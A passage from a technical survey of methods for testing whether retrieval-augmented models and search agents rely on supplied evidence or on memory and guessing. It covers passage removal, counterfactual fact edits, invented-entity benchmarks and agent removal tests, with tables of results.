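### Removing or replacing a whole passage

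Other researchers remove whole passages, which is much easier than finding every sentence that states a fact. In Jain and Vedam's main experiment, the model received the five best passages from a keyword search and reported which ones it had used. The software then picked one passage, preferably one that the model had reported using and that HotpotQA listed as support. It removed that passage, replaced it with a related one that did not support the answer, or added a second copy.

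| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 54% | 39% | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | 69% | 48% | 49% | 67% |

The figures are the percentages of correct answers. The first row covers 200 questions and the others 100 each.

Replacing a passage is closer to the five-version test than removing it, because the model still receives five passages on the right subject. Without the evidence in the replaced passage, GPT-5.2 still answered 49% of the questions correctly, about seven-tenths of its original score.

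Some of those answers may have come from a second supporting passage, which most HotpotQA questions have and which may still have been in the prompt. GPT-5.2 may also have been able to answer many of the questions without any passages, but the researchers did not test this. They did test Qwen-3 8B without passages, and it answered 22% correctly, compared with 27% after the replacement. On those figures, the remaining passages added only about 5 points. The comparison is loose, because the researchers told the model to use its own knowledge when it had no passages and to use only the context in the other prompts.

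If related passages prompt correct guesses, a closely related replacement should lead to more correct answers than a random one. But in a smaller experiment with Qwen-3 8B and about 99 questions, accuracy was 35.4% whether the replacement was random, similar to the question or similar to the removed passage. The random replacements may not have differed much from the others, though, if they came from the same ten HotpotQA paragraphs, most of which are on related subjects. The other four passages also stayed in place, so the model had related text to guess from in every version.

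Individual cases show behavior that is not visible in the averages. One question asked for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. With the article on Brown County, Kansas, the model correctly answered 9,984. Without it, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, as a model that relies on the passage should. Another question asked for the birth year of a manga artist (1962). The model first answered 1970 with a confidence of 0.5. With a replacement passage, it answered 1968 with a confidence of 0.9. Both answers were wrong, so the change does not affect accuracy, but the related passage made the model much more confident in a false answer.

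### Why removing a document is not enough

A document that contains the deciding sentence usually also contains plenty of nearby text, so removing the document removes both. In the invented example, 78 answers are correct with the deciding sentence and 28 with unrelated passages. Removing all the relevant documents would therefore reduce the number of correct answers by about 50, although only 23 of those depend on the deciding sentence.

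Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, ran a test of this sort on BAR-RAG, a method that trains a model on sets of passages that are difficult but sufficient. The model had learned to cite the documents it used. The researchers ran each question with all the retrieved documents, then without the cited ones, and then with only the cited ones.

| Dataset | All documents | Cited documents removed | Only cited documents |
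|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.9 | 20.4 | 47.3 |
| HotpotQA | 38.8 | 12.2 | 38.5 |
| Bamboogle | 39.6 | 15.3 | 40.1 |

The figures are exact match scores for a version of BAR-RAG based on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the cited documents lowered the score by 24 to 27 points on each dataset. Removing all the others, shown in the last column as a kind of control, had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the citations identify the documents that influenced the answers, which is not true of every system.

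The researchers present the test as a way to tell whether the model genuinely uses evidence, but a model that guesses from context would give the same result. Suppose the model guesses "Calder" from the biography and cites the biography as its source. When the tester removes the biography, the model can no longer guess the answer. When the tester keeps only the biography, the model still answers "Calder". The answer depends on the cited document, even though that document never states who designed the library.

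To tell the two apart, the tester has to keep the document and hide only the sentence that states the fact. If the document has no such sentence, it never supported the answer.

### Putting the evidence back

The test also works in reverse. If a model gets a question wrong after losing the evidence, the tester can put the evidence back and see whether the model then answers correctly. As a control, the tester puts back the same amount of text that is not evidence.

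Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, did this for AI agents, which often shorten their working text to save space. An agent normally keeps what it needs for its current question and may delete what a later question will need. The researchers used MultiRC, a dataset of short texts with several questions each, where annotators marked the evidence sentences. An OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, kept the quarter of the sentences that seemed most necessary for one question. It then read the shortened text and judged whether proposed answers to the other questions were correct.

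For questions where shortening the text had removed some of the evidence, the model judged 68% of the proposed answers correctly with the shortened text, compared with 89% with the full text. Restoring some of the deleted evidence raised accuracy with the shortened text to 78%, while restoring the same number of other sentences raised it to 71%. Of the 2,795 judgements that were right with the full text but wrong with the shortened text, restoring evidence corrected 46% and restoring other sentences corrected 20%.

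The 46% understates how much the evidence mattered, because for many questions only part of it was restored. For questions with all of their evidence restored, this corrected 86% of the errors, compared with 21% for the control. For questions still missing some evidence, the figures were 31% and 19%.

The 20% is unlikely to be random variation, since gpt-6-luna gave identical judgements when the researchers repeated 100 readings of the full texts. Some of the restored sentences may have been evidence that the annotators had failed to mark. Others may have made a proposed answer look likely without stating it. The model was instructed to reject any answer that the text did not support, so when the evidence for a true answer was missing, rejecting it as instructed counted as an error. If restoring sentences that were not evidence then led the model to accept the answer, it was probably guessing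 from context.

In a cleaner comparison, the same team gave the model two shortened texts with the same number of sentences, one with the evidence and one without it. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia articles, the model's accuracy was 50 percentage points higher with the evidence. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the difference was about 18 points. Trial reports tend to state their main results more than once, so the texts without the marked evidence may still have contained the fact.

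Another of their tests shows why the model also needs to be tested with no text. It used multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about long conversations between two people. The model answered 81% of them correctly without seeing any of the conversation. Most correct answers in that test therefore don't show whether the model had the evidence.

The FEVER results also show that a model's verdicts can match the official labels more often without being better supported by the text it was given. Keeping the sentences that seemed necessary for one claim, instead of deleting sentences at random, raised the model's accuracy on other claims by about 25 points when measured against the official labels. Yao and colleagues then scored each verdict by what the remaining text supported, so "not enough information" was correct when all the evidence for a claim was gone. On that measure, the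 method was no better than random deletion.

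## Changing the fact instead of hiding it

If a model answers "Calder" with or without the council minutes, hiding the sentence that states the answer cannot show whether the model used it. A tester can learn more by changing the name in that sentence.

Suppose Calder did design the library, and the tester changes the line in the minutes to "Ruth Amsel drew the plans for the Marlow Street library" but leaves the Calder biography as it was. A model that now answers "Amsel" used the line, since nothing else in the prompt or in its training connects anyone named Amsel with the library. If the model still answers "Calder", it relied on its memory or the biography instead of the line.

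The test works only if a guess would not produce the new name. Jonas Pell would be a poor choice, because a biography of Calder might well mention her pupil. The tester should also leave the rest of the text unchanged. Replacing "Calder" with "Amsel" everywhere would turn the biography into one of Amsel, so even a model that guesses would answer "Amsel".

### What each answer shows

In the invented test of 100 questions, hiding the deciding sentence showed that the model used it for at least 23 of its correct answers and possibly for all of them. Suppose the tester now changes the name in each deciding sentence, and the model gives the new name on 60 questions, the old name on 25, and another answer or none on 15. If the model treats an edited sentence as it would treat the original, it used the deciding sentence for at least 60 of its correct answers, not just 23.

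A new name is good evidence that the model read the edited line in the minutes, but the 25 old names are harder to interpret. The tester can replace the biography with unrelated text and ask again. If the answer changes to "Amsel", the biography had outweighed the edited line. If it stays "Calder", the model probably remembers the fact, which the tester can check with a closed-book question. But the model may also have read the edited line and rejected it as a mistake, so an old name is only weak evidence that the model did not read the line.

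### One altered statement, two instructions

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind on fifteen systems, including seven large commercial models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each question, they prepared two versions of a passage that differed in one statement. In their invented example, an institute was founded in Northbridge in one version and in Southbridge in the other.

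The researchers gave each system two instructions in turn. The strict one was to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken. The soft one was to prefer the model's own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts. They also placed the statement near the beginning, middle or end of the passage.

The table shows how often the systems gave the altered answer on TriviaQA, first with the strict instruction and then with the soft one. It covers only questions that each system had answered correctly closed-book.

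| Systems | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial models | 20.3% / 8.6% | 20.2% / 8.0% | 25.3% / 12.7% |
| Four open models with 7–9 billion parameters | 34.5% / 22.9% | 34.1% / 22.5% | 42.5% / 28.1% |
| Four search agents, with live search switched off | 47.7% / 36.9% | 44.2% / 35.7% | 52.2% / 40.1% |

The commercial models' strict rates, averaged over the three positions, ranged from 16% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 30% for HY4-Preview, with GPT-5.6 at 20%. The differences between positions are less certain than the difference between instructions. In a separate check with confidence intervals, the altered answer was more common when the statement came at the end than in the middle, but only under the strict instruction.

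Measuring accuracy on unedited passages would have missed the effect of the instructions, because the commercial models scored about 90% under both. When the passages were edited, the strict instruction made the models adopt the altered answer about 12 percentage points more often.

Zhou and colleagues count an altered answer as a failure because the model replaced a correct answer with a false one. But an altered answer is also the clearest evidence a tester can get that the model used the passage.

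Commercial models may read the passage more often than their low rates suggest. In one example, Llama 3 8B received a passage edited to support "Uncharted" where the correct answer was "Tomb Raider". It answered "Tomb Raider" under the soft instruction and "Uncharted" under the strict one. The passage was the same both times, so the model could use the altered statement even though its first answer did not reflect it.

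Faulty edits explain little of the resistance. Human annotators checked 200 of the TriviaQA edits and found that 91.5% supported the altered answer, kept the relation in the question, read fluently and did not give away the original answer.

### Why a single sentence is more persuasive

Other tests have found much higher rates. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before a question, with no other text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models gave their own answer first and were then shown the sentence as information from a new source, the rates for Claude and GPT-5.5 fell to about 85%.

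Some of the difference from *RAG-Stress* may come from scoring. Jeripity Venkata searched the answers for words from the false name, and so may have counted answers that mentioned the name only to reject it. Some questions were also about obscure facts that the models may not have learned. But for four of the five models, the rate was almost as high for famous subjects as for obscure ones, so weak memory of the facts is unlikely to be the main reason.

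Nearby text is a more likely explanation. An edited passage usually keeps many details that fit the old answer, while a single sentence has none around it. If the minutes name Amsel but also praise the library's likeness to "her earlier town hall", that detail still points to Calder.

Jeripity Venkata uses a similar argument to reconcile two older results. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, and models kept their old answers about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues gave models fluent new passages written to support a false answer, and models followed about 96% of them.

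A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave two small models a short edited passage along with three passages from other questions that contained neither answer. Llama 3 8B adopted the altered answer 64.5% of the time under the strict instruction and 50.5% under the soft one, compared with about 38% and 26% in the main test. With the unedited passage, it gave the altered answer at most 0.3% of the time, so it was not already inclined to give it. But the second experiment used different questions and settings, so the lack of nearby text may only partly explain the higher rates.

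### Whether a strict instruction stops guessing

*In RAG We Trust?* provides evidence that a strict instruction does stop it, since the model declined to answer in all 147 runs with unrelated text. The paper concludes that under such an instruction, the passages replace the model's memory instead of competing with it. It tested one compressed model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 37 different questions.

The same experiment also used software to alter up to three of the retrieved passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a "not". Of the questions the model had answered correctly from the original passages, 36% were no longer answered correctly after one passage was altered, 54% after two and 72% after three. When the software found nothing to change, the figure was 0.4%.

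At most 24% of the model's answers contained an altered value, and more than half of those answers also said that the information was insufficient. With three altered passages, the model declined to answer 63% of the time.

Unrelated text is a poor substitute for nearby text in this test because it gives a model nothing to guess from. It can also keep the model from using what it remembers. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models ignored what they knew in over 60% of cases when given a passage, relevant or not.

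Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, came closer to the right comparison. Setiawan gave three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters five passages that a retriever had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer's name. When told to decline if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. So the instruction also worked with related text for these models.

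Experiments by Cuconasu and colleagues suggest otherwise. The researchers also told a model to decline, yet for more than 60% of their questions, at least one related passage would make it answer at least four times out of five. The two results are compatible, because Cuconasu and colleagues tested passages one at a time and counted a question if any of the top ten had this effect. Setiawan also made the models write "answer" or "abstain" in a separate field, which may make declining easier. Neither experiment used passages like the Calder biography, which contains the correct name without stating the fact.

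Setiawan then replaced one of the five passages with an edited one that supported a wrong answer. With the same instruction, the models now answered 41.6% of the questions, with rates from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and datasets. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were correct. The instruction asks the model to judge whether the passages contain enough information, and a false statement can pass that check just as easily.

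The remaining third of the answers, covering about 14% of the questions, named something else. Some of these may be shortened forms of the planted name, since the scoring required the full name. The rest suggest that a passage that seems to contain an answer can make a model more willing to answer, even with something the passage doesn't state.

These edits changed every mention of the name in the passage, so a model that simply picked the most prominent name would also have given the planted one. A model's repeating the planted name is therefore weaker evidence that it read the passage than it is in *RAG-Stress*.

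A strict instruction therefore affects whether a model answers, but it does not guarantee that the answer comes from a sentence that settles it. It can also distort comparisons between models. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRGB Benchmark* that a model that follows instructions well is more likely to decline to answer, so a test with such an instruction partly measures instruction-following.

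### Replacing every name

Another approach is to remove memory from the start by asking about things that do not exist. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, built a system called SeedRG that converts existing questions in this way:

1. A language model maps the people, places and things in the question and its passages, and how they relate.
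2. It replaces each one with an unfamiliar name of the same type, in the question, the passages and the answer.
3. The software checks that the relations are still the same.
4. A model tries the new question three times without passages. If it is right even once, the software discards the question and tries other names.

For example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer became one about a band called Mellow Vibes Harmony. The table gives the percentages of correct answers on 74 HotpotQA questions before and after this conversion.

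| Model | No passages, original | No passages, converted | Supporting passages, original | Supporting passages, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 43.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 | 13.5 | 93.2 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1 | 4.1 | 81.1 | 51.4 |

The conversion removed most of the closed-book answers. It also reduced them on two other datasets, from 39–82% to 6–17%. Asking a language model to write new questions worked less well, because the questions were often about familiar subjects, such as the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*. The models answered 18–53% of those questions without passages.

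The last two columns are harder to explain. Every model did much worse on the converted questions even with the supporting passages, and GPT-5 lost about 41 points. The models may have recalled many of the original answers from memory even when the evidence was in the prompt. But changing the names may also have made the passages inconsistent or the answers harder to match. For instance, the converted answer to the question about the singer is "Galician-Welsh", which a model might easily word differently.

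Preventing the model from answering from memory also exposed differences between retrieval methods. GPT-5 scored between 84% and 87% with each of four methods on the original HotpotQA questions, but its scores ranged from 30% to 47% on the converted questions.

SeedRG's filter removes questions whose answers a model can guess without any text, but not those it can guess from a nearby passage, such as the one about the Marlow Street library.

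### Changing the same fact several times

The benchmark by Tan and colleagues keeps real subjects but changes the facts about them. Language models wrote documents with a blank for the value that determines the answer, and software filled the blank with different values of the same type, such as dates. In the main test, each model answered every question three times, with a different value in the document each time.

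A model that ignores the value in the passage would tend to give the same answer each time, so it could be right at most once if the three values differ. The Qwen2.5 models gave a mix of right and wrong answers on about 30% of questions. With only one edited version, the tester would have concluded that the model read the value for some of these questions and not for others, depending on which value the tester chose.

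The main score averages the results on the three versions, so a model can still get partial credit for a lucky match. Counting a question as correct only if all three answers are right would be a stricter test of reading. The best model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the English questions.

The prompts also include documents about related subjects. In one example, one document says Mozart performed the *Turkish March* on November 9, 1786, and another dates a performance by Bobby McFerrin to October 7, 1783. The dates are not real, but a model only has to match the performer with the date. GPT-4o answered October 7, 1783, so it had clearly not relied on memory, but it had still taken a plausible date from a related document.

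### Guesses that work in an invented world

*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using GPT-4o to invent fifteen series of events, with new people and organisations, and write articles about each event. Questions about these events should not become easier as models learn more about the real world, unlike questions about recent real events.

GPT-4 Turbo answered a sample of the questions by choosing from four possible answers, without seeing the articles. On questions about the number of days between two events, it was right 24.4% of the time, about the same as random guessing. On the multi-hop questions, it was right 53.6% of the time, although it could not have learned any of the facts.

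A difference like this can arise because people and organisations behave in familiar ways, even in fiction, whereas nothing makes nine days more likely than twelve. For example, one question asks what a critic questioned about a new ethical certification programme. The answer is whether it would be robust enough to address systemic issues, which is a common criticism of such programmes. The researchers suspect that the right answers may also have looked more probable to GPT-4 Turbo because a related model had written the questions.

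They also tested what happens when a fact is missing. Models received all the articles up to a certain date, except those that stated one of the two facts needed to answer the question. One of the seven answer options was that the question was unanswerable. In a smaller test, GPT-4 Turbo answered 88% of the multi-hop questions correctly with all the evidence, but chose "unanswerable" for only 25.3% when evidence was missing.

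Models had the most trouble when the articles still contained the answer but not the fact that linked it to the question. In 70–91% of their errors here, the seven open models in the main test gave the original answer as if nothing were missing. This is the same shortcut as copying Calder's year of birth from her biography.

This is very different from declining every question about unrelated text. The experiments used different models and prompts, but both gave the model a clear way to decline. *NeoQA* left a lot of related text in the prompt, including a ready-made answer, and many models gave that answer. A few of these questions may have been answerable, since human annotators agreed with the official labels 94% of the time.

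### One text that fits two worlds

Invented names prevent the model from recalling the answer, but a sensible guess can still be right much more often than a random one. To remove that advantage, a tester can write two versions of the facts that both fit the text the model sees. In one version Calder designed the library, and in the other Pell did. If the model sees only the biography, any guess that is right in the first version is wrong in the second.

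On a test split equally between the two worlds, a system that always answers "Calder" would score 50%, down from 85% in the original town. The tester can then show the model the deciding sentence from each world in turn. A model that uses the sentence will get both answers right, while one that relies on the biography will get only one.

*Why Didn't It Check?* uses two hidden worlds to study unsupported answers. Each prompt contains a table of five candidates and a rule for deciding which one qualifies, but one relevant value is missing. The model can look it up with a single request, and the prompt states that a missing value means "unknown, not false". The value leaves exactly one candidate qualified in one world but not in the other, where the correct response is that the table establishes no single candidate.

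Software can detect an unsupported answer without knowing the true value of the missing fact. It tries each permitted value and works out the correct answer for each. If those answers differ, the visible text is insufficient, and a model that gives one of them without looking up the value has guessed.

In 64 such cases, Qwen3-32B gave the 21 unsupported answers mentioned earlier, 11 of which were right by accident. When the software supplied the missing value, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones, which now had support.

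A larger experiment tested whether the new information was responsible for such corrections, or whether the model would change its answer whenever it got a second chance. The same model gave 33 unsupported answers in 512 responses. The researcher continued each of those 33 exchanges in three ways, using replies of the same length and format. The model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when the reply contained a value that ruled it out. It kept its answer in all 33 when the value supported it, and also when the reply contained no value, so a second chance alone did not cause the corrections.

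The tasks were small and artificial, and their gaps were explicit, which made missing evidence much easier to notice than it would be in a biography. In a similar experiment with 512 responses, Gemma 4 looked up the value every time and gave no unsupported answers. The even split between right and wrong guesses resulted from the design, so it does not predict how often guesses succeed on real questions.

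## Search agents when the supporting documents are removed

A search agent is a language model that can search more than once for the same question. It reads the results of each search, then decides whether to search again, open a document or answer. In most of the systems described so far, software chose the passages before the model started to write. An agent writes its own queries, so a guess can affect which passages it sees next.

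Suppose an agent reads that Ines Calder designed the town hall and then searches for "Ines Calder Marlow Street library". The results are mostly pages about Calder, which make "Calder" look even more likely. A search for "Marlow Street library council minutes" might have found the line that names Jonas Pell.

### How a guess affects the search

*SciExplore* (2026), which tests agents on scientific questions, describes a "guess-and-verify" strategy in which the agent comes up with a likely answer from memory and then searches mainly to confirm it or rule it out.

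*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where guessing first went wrong. The correct answer was the mountain bluebird, and the clues pointed to the US state of Idaho. One clue was that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took this to mean that the state could be outside the US, settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted every other clue to fit, and answered "Himalayan monal". Kimi K2.6 also started from guesses, but it tried one state after another, checked each against the clues, and reached Idaho. So guessing first can be a sensible way to search if the agent drops guesses that fail.

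Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a wrong guess changes what an agent finds. They wrote small collections of documents about invented people and events that supported a right and a wrong answer equally. In some runs, the user suggested the wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The suggestion made GPT-5.6 Luna's searches 55.5 percentage points less likely to return any document supporting the right answer, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found and opened such documents about as often as they did without the suggestion, but their accuracy fell by 15 and 21 points. The suggestion had no detectable effect on three larger Claude models.

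The search tool matched keywords, so a query that repeated the wrong name returned documents containing it. The agents may also have been deferring to the user. When they had to state their own guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) got different results with a larger collection of real documents in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*. They added a wrong guess to the conversation before the agent searched. Qwen3.5 then found 51% of the documents that contained the answer, compared with 50% without the guess, and Nemotron found 31% instead of 25%. The guess mainly affected the final answers, where the share that repeated it rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. The guess was usually the model's own closed-book answer, so it may have influenced the agents' searches even when it was not added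 to the conversation.

### The LiveBrowseComp removal test

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether agents find answers by searching or mostly check answers they already know. Much of the work uses BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that usually require a long web search. One question asks for the name of a learning institution, and the clues include a three-day event it held in 2002.

The models first answered closed-book, without search tools. Their score was pass@4, the share of questions a model gets right at least once in four tries. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp. Across six models and four sets of questions, closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

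The researchers then gave the agents a search tool but removed the supporting documents. They used *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which pairs 830 of the questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had checked which documents support the clues in each question and which contain the final answer. Each question has about six supporting documents, about three of which contain the answer. Removing all of these from the search index left unrelated documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

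| Model | Closed-book | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did much worse with this search tool than with no tool at all.

To explain the result, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. With the full collection, more than half of every model's queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. The share rose above 60% later in the search. When a search returned supporting evidence, the model used it within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time.

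That last figure may understate how well agents read, because it counts each retrieval separately and agents often retrieve the same document again. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that 20–29% of searches returned only evidence the agent had already seen. An agent that retrieved a document three times but used it only once would have a rate of one in three, even if its answer came from that document.

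### Why searching did worse than not searching

The average score was 20 points lower when agents searched without the supporting documents than when they answered closed-book. Agents that search can still use everything they remember, so this is good evidence that related text does not always add correct guesses to what a model already knows.

It is weaker evidence about guessing from context in general, because the two conditions differed in more than the documents.

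Declining to answer is probably a large part of the explanation. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. The search prompt used for most models told them to cross-check sources and avoid "unsupported speculation". An agent that remembers the right answer but declines to give it because it finds no support is following that instruction, but it scores zero.

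In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar removal test and counted refusals separately. They removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. The table shows the results for their standard agent, which combined keyword and embedding search. The closed-book column comes from a separate test with 1,000 questions per dataset.

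| Dataset | Correct closed-book | Correct after removal | Wrong after removal | Declined after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59.7% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 66.0% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 59.6% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 91.3% |
| MuSiQue | 34.0% | 9.8% | 17.5% | 72.8% |

On average, the agent declined 76.7% of the questions and answered 10.5% correctly, compared with 51.1% closed-book. If it had declined equally often whether or not it knew the answer, refusals alone would have cut its accuracy to about 11.9%, so they can account for nearly the whole drop. When the agent did answer, it was right 45% of the time, which is below its closed-book accuracy, so there is no sign that the remaining passages improved its guesses.

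The *LiveBrowseComp* scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers, so we can't do the same calculation for them. Models also vary widely in how often they decline to answer. In Pagadala and colleagues' tests, which didn't use search tools, Gemma declined 58% of the time when given text that was probably on topic but lacked the answer's name, while Nemotron declined less than 1% of the time.

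**The removal test also deleted what was probably the best material for guessing correctly.** About half of the supporting documents in BrowseComp-Plus are nearby passages, which support a clue without containing the answer. The test removed these along with the documents that state the answer. In the library example, this is like removing both the Calder biography and the council minutes, and leaving pages about architects in other towns. Hiding only the deciding sentence, as described earlier, would have left the biography in place.

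This may also explain why the single-step results look different. When Joren and colleagues tested GPT-4o on HotpotQA, it did better with insufficient passages than with none. Those passages could still include one of the two facts the question needed, which gives a model much more useful information than hard negatives do.

**The answers are hard to guess.** If one architect designed 85 of a town's 100 public buildings, a page about that architect makes it easy to guess who designed any one of them. But a page about some school's three-day event does little to identify the particular school a question asks about. Pagadala and colleagues found support for this when they tested models on BrowseComp-Plus questions that each had got wrong closed-book, using related text that did not contain the answer's name. Their figures imply that every model then answered fewer than 1% correctly. The models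 had also just seen their own wrong answer stated as fact, which probably lowered their accuracy, but such a low rate suggests that related text gives little help in guessing the answers to these questions.

**Long searches and misleading documents** could also lead an agent to drop a correct answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that search results made up 66–85% of the text an agent had accumulated by the end, so an early idea may get lost. When an agent in the *LiveBrowseComp* tests ran out of steps or space, the software prompted it to answer based on the information it had gathered, which also discourages answering from memory. The hard negatives may also have suggested plausible wrong answers, as the Uttarakhand pages did for GLM 5.1.

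Allowing four tries may favour closed-book answering, because a model that is unsure can give four different guesses and get credit if any of them is right. If each try had an independent 7.3% chance of being right, pass@4 would be about 26%. An agent that finds the same misleading document every time benefits much less from trying again.

A fairer test would use the same instruction throughout and record refusals. It would compare an index of unrelated documents with one that keeps the related passages and hides only the statements of the answer. If agents did better with the second index, the related passages would be helping them, either by making the answer easier to guess or by prompting the model to recall a stored fact.

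### Questions about the last 90 days

*LiveBrowseComp* also introduces 335 new questions that models are unlikely to answer from memory. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the set was built. The facts come from regularly updated sources on news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. The set excludes widely reported events and any question that at least one of three human testers could solve within 30 minutes.

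All eleven models scored below 2% closed-book. With live web search, their average accuracy on the new questions over four tries ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4, compared with 51.4–77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but its scores give a range of 14 to 36. DeepSeek v3.2 had the smallest drop. It scored lowest on BrowseComp (51.4%) but second-highest of the seven open models on the new questions (37.6%).

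The new questions are probably not much harder for people than the BrowseComp questions. Human searchers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones. This supports the view that memory had raised the agents' BrowseComp scores. But all the agents used the same search service, and if it covers recent, obscure pages poorly, that would also lower their scores on the new questions.

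Models can't answer most questions about recent facts from memory, but they can still guess from related pages. In *NeoQA*, for example, models did better than chance on some questions about entirely invented events. Repeating the removal test on the new questions would be more informative than the original test because closed-book scores are below 2%, so a much higher score once the supporting documents are removed would be hard to explain by memory.

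### True answers to a slightly different question

Related documents can also lead an agent to a wrong answer without containing anything false. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents use the answer to a slightly different question. For example, a page may correctly say that the singer Mercedes Sosa released two studio albums between 2001 and 2009, but "two" is the wrong answer if the question asks about 2000 to 2009.

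The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each one into a similar-looking question with a different answer. They then added ten records answering the rewritten question to the documents the agent could find, and asked the agent the original question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the percentage of runs in which the agent gave the answer to the rewritten question.

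| Model | XBench | GAIA | BrowseComp-Plus | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | −17.3 / 27.0% | −8.7 / 17.7% | −7.7 / 36.3% | −2.0 / 17.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | −12.3 / 23.0% | −5.7 / 22.0% | −9.7 / 29.0% | −6.4 / 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3.3 / 7.7% | −5.3 / 10.7% | +9.3 / 5.0% | −2.0 / 13.7% |

Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average, but agents gave the other question's answer in about 19% of runs. The difference is partly because they did so on many questions they were already getting wrong, which could not lower accuracy further. On XBench, Tongyi DeepResearch gave the other answer on 21% of the questions it had previously got right and 41% of those it had got wrong. It may have given some of these answers anyway.

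Gemini's improvement on BrowseComp-Plus shows that the same kind of document can also help. In one case, the agent treated the other question's answer as a clue and kept searching. The researchers also examined 100 XBench runs each for Tongyi DeepResearch and Gemini. The added records appeared in the search results in every run, but Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2.

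These rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary searches, where an agent would rarely find ten records that all answer the same wrong question. Some of the records may also be false, since human annotators checked 40 of the rewritten answers and confirmed only 34 as correct for the rewritten question. But all 40 were wrong for the original question, so the test still measures whether agents notice that the records answer a different one.

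### Wrong answers that match the documents

An answer taken from the wrong part of a relevant document can look very well supported. Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, developed a score for choosing between several attempts at the same question. It measures how many of the words in the agent's written answer $P$ also appear in the best-matching document $d$ that the agent retrieved:

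$$w=\max_d \frac{|T(P)\cap T(d)|}{|T(P)|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of words in a text. The agent tries each question eight times, and the final answer is the one with the highest total score.

On BrowseComp-Plus, the method chose the right answer for 590 of the 616 questions that Tongyi DeepResearch had answered correctly at least once. In 24 of the 26 failures, a wrong attempt had found documents on the right topic, drawn the wrong conclusion and scored higher because its wording matched those documents. The error analysis doesn't cover the other 214 questions, where all eight attempts were wrong, so the method could only pick a wrong answer.

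Word overlap can't distinguish an answer that a document states from one it suggests. For example, an explanation of why Calder designed the library, full of names and dates from her biography, would get a high overlap score. In another test, the researchers compared each answer with documents from a different attempt at the same question. The score separated right answers from wrong ones just as well, so it doesn't depend on the documents that led to that answer.

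### Correcting an earlier guess

Pagadala and colleagues also tested whether a model gives up a wrong guess when it receives the evidence. They took wrong closed-book answers from four open models, put each answer back into the conversation, and supplied passages containing the right answer. The models had no search tools in this test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No earlier answer | Model's own wrong answer stated as fact | User insists on the wrong answer |
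|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| gpt-oss | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Nemotron | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

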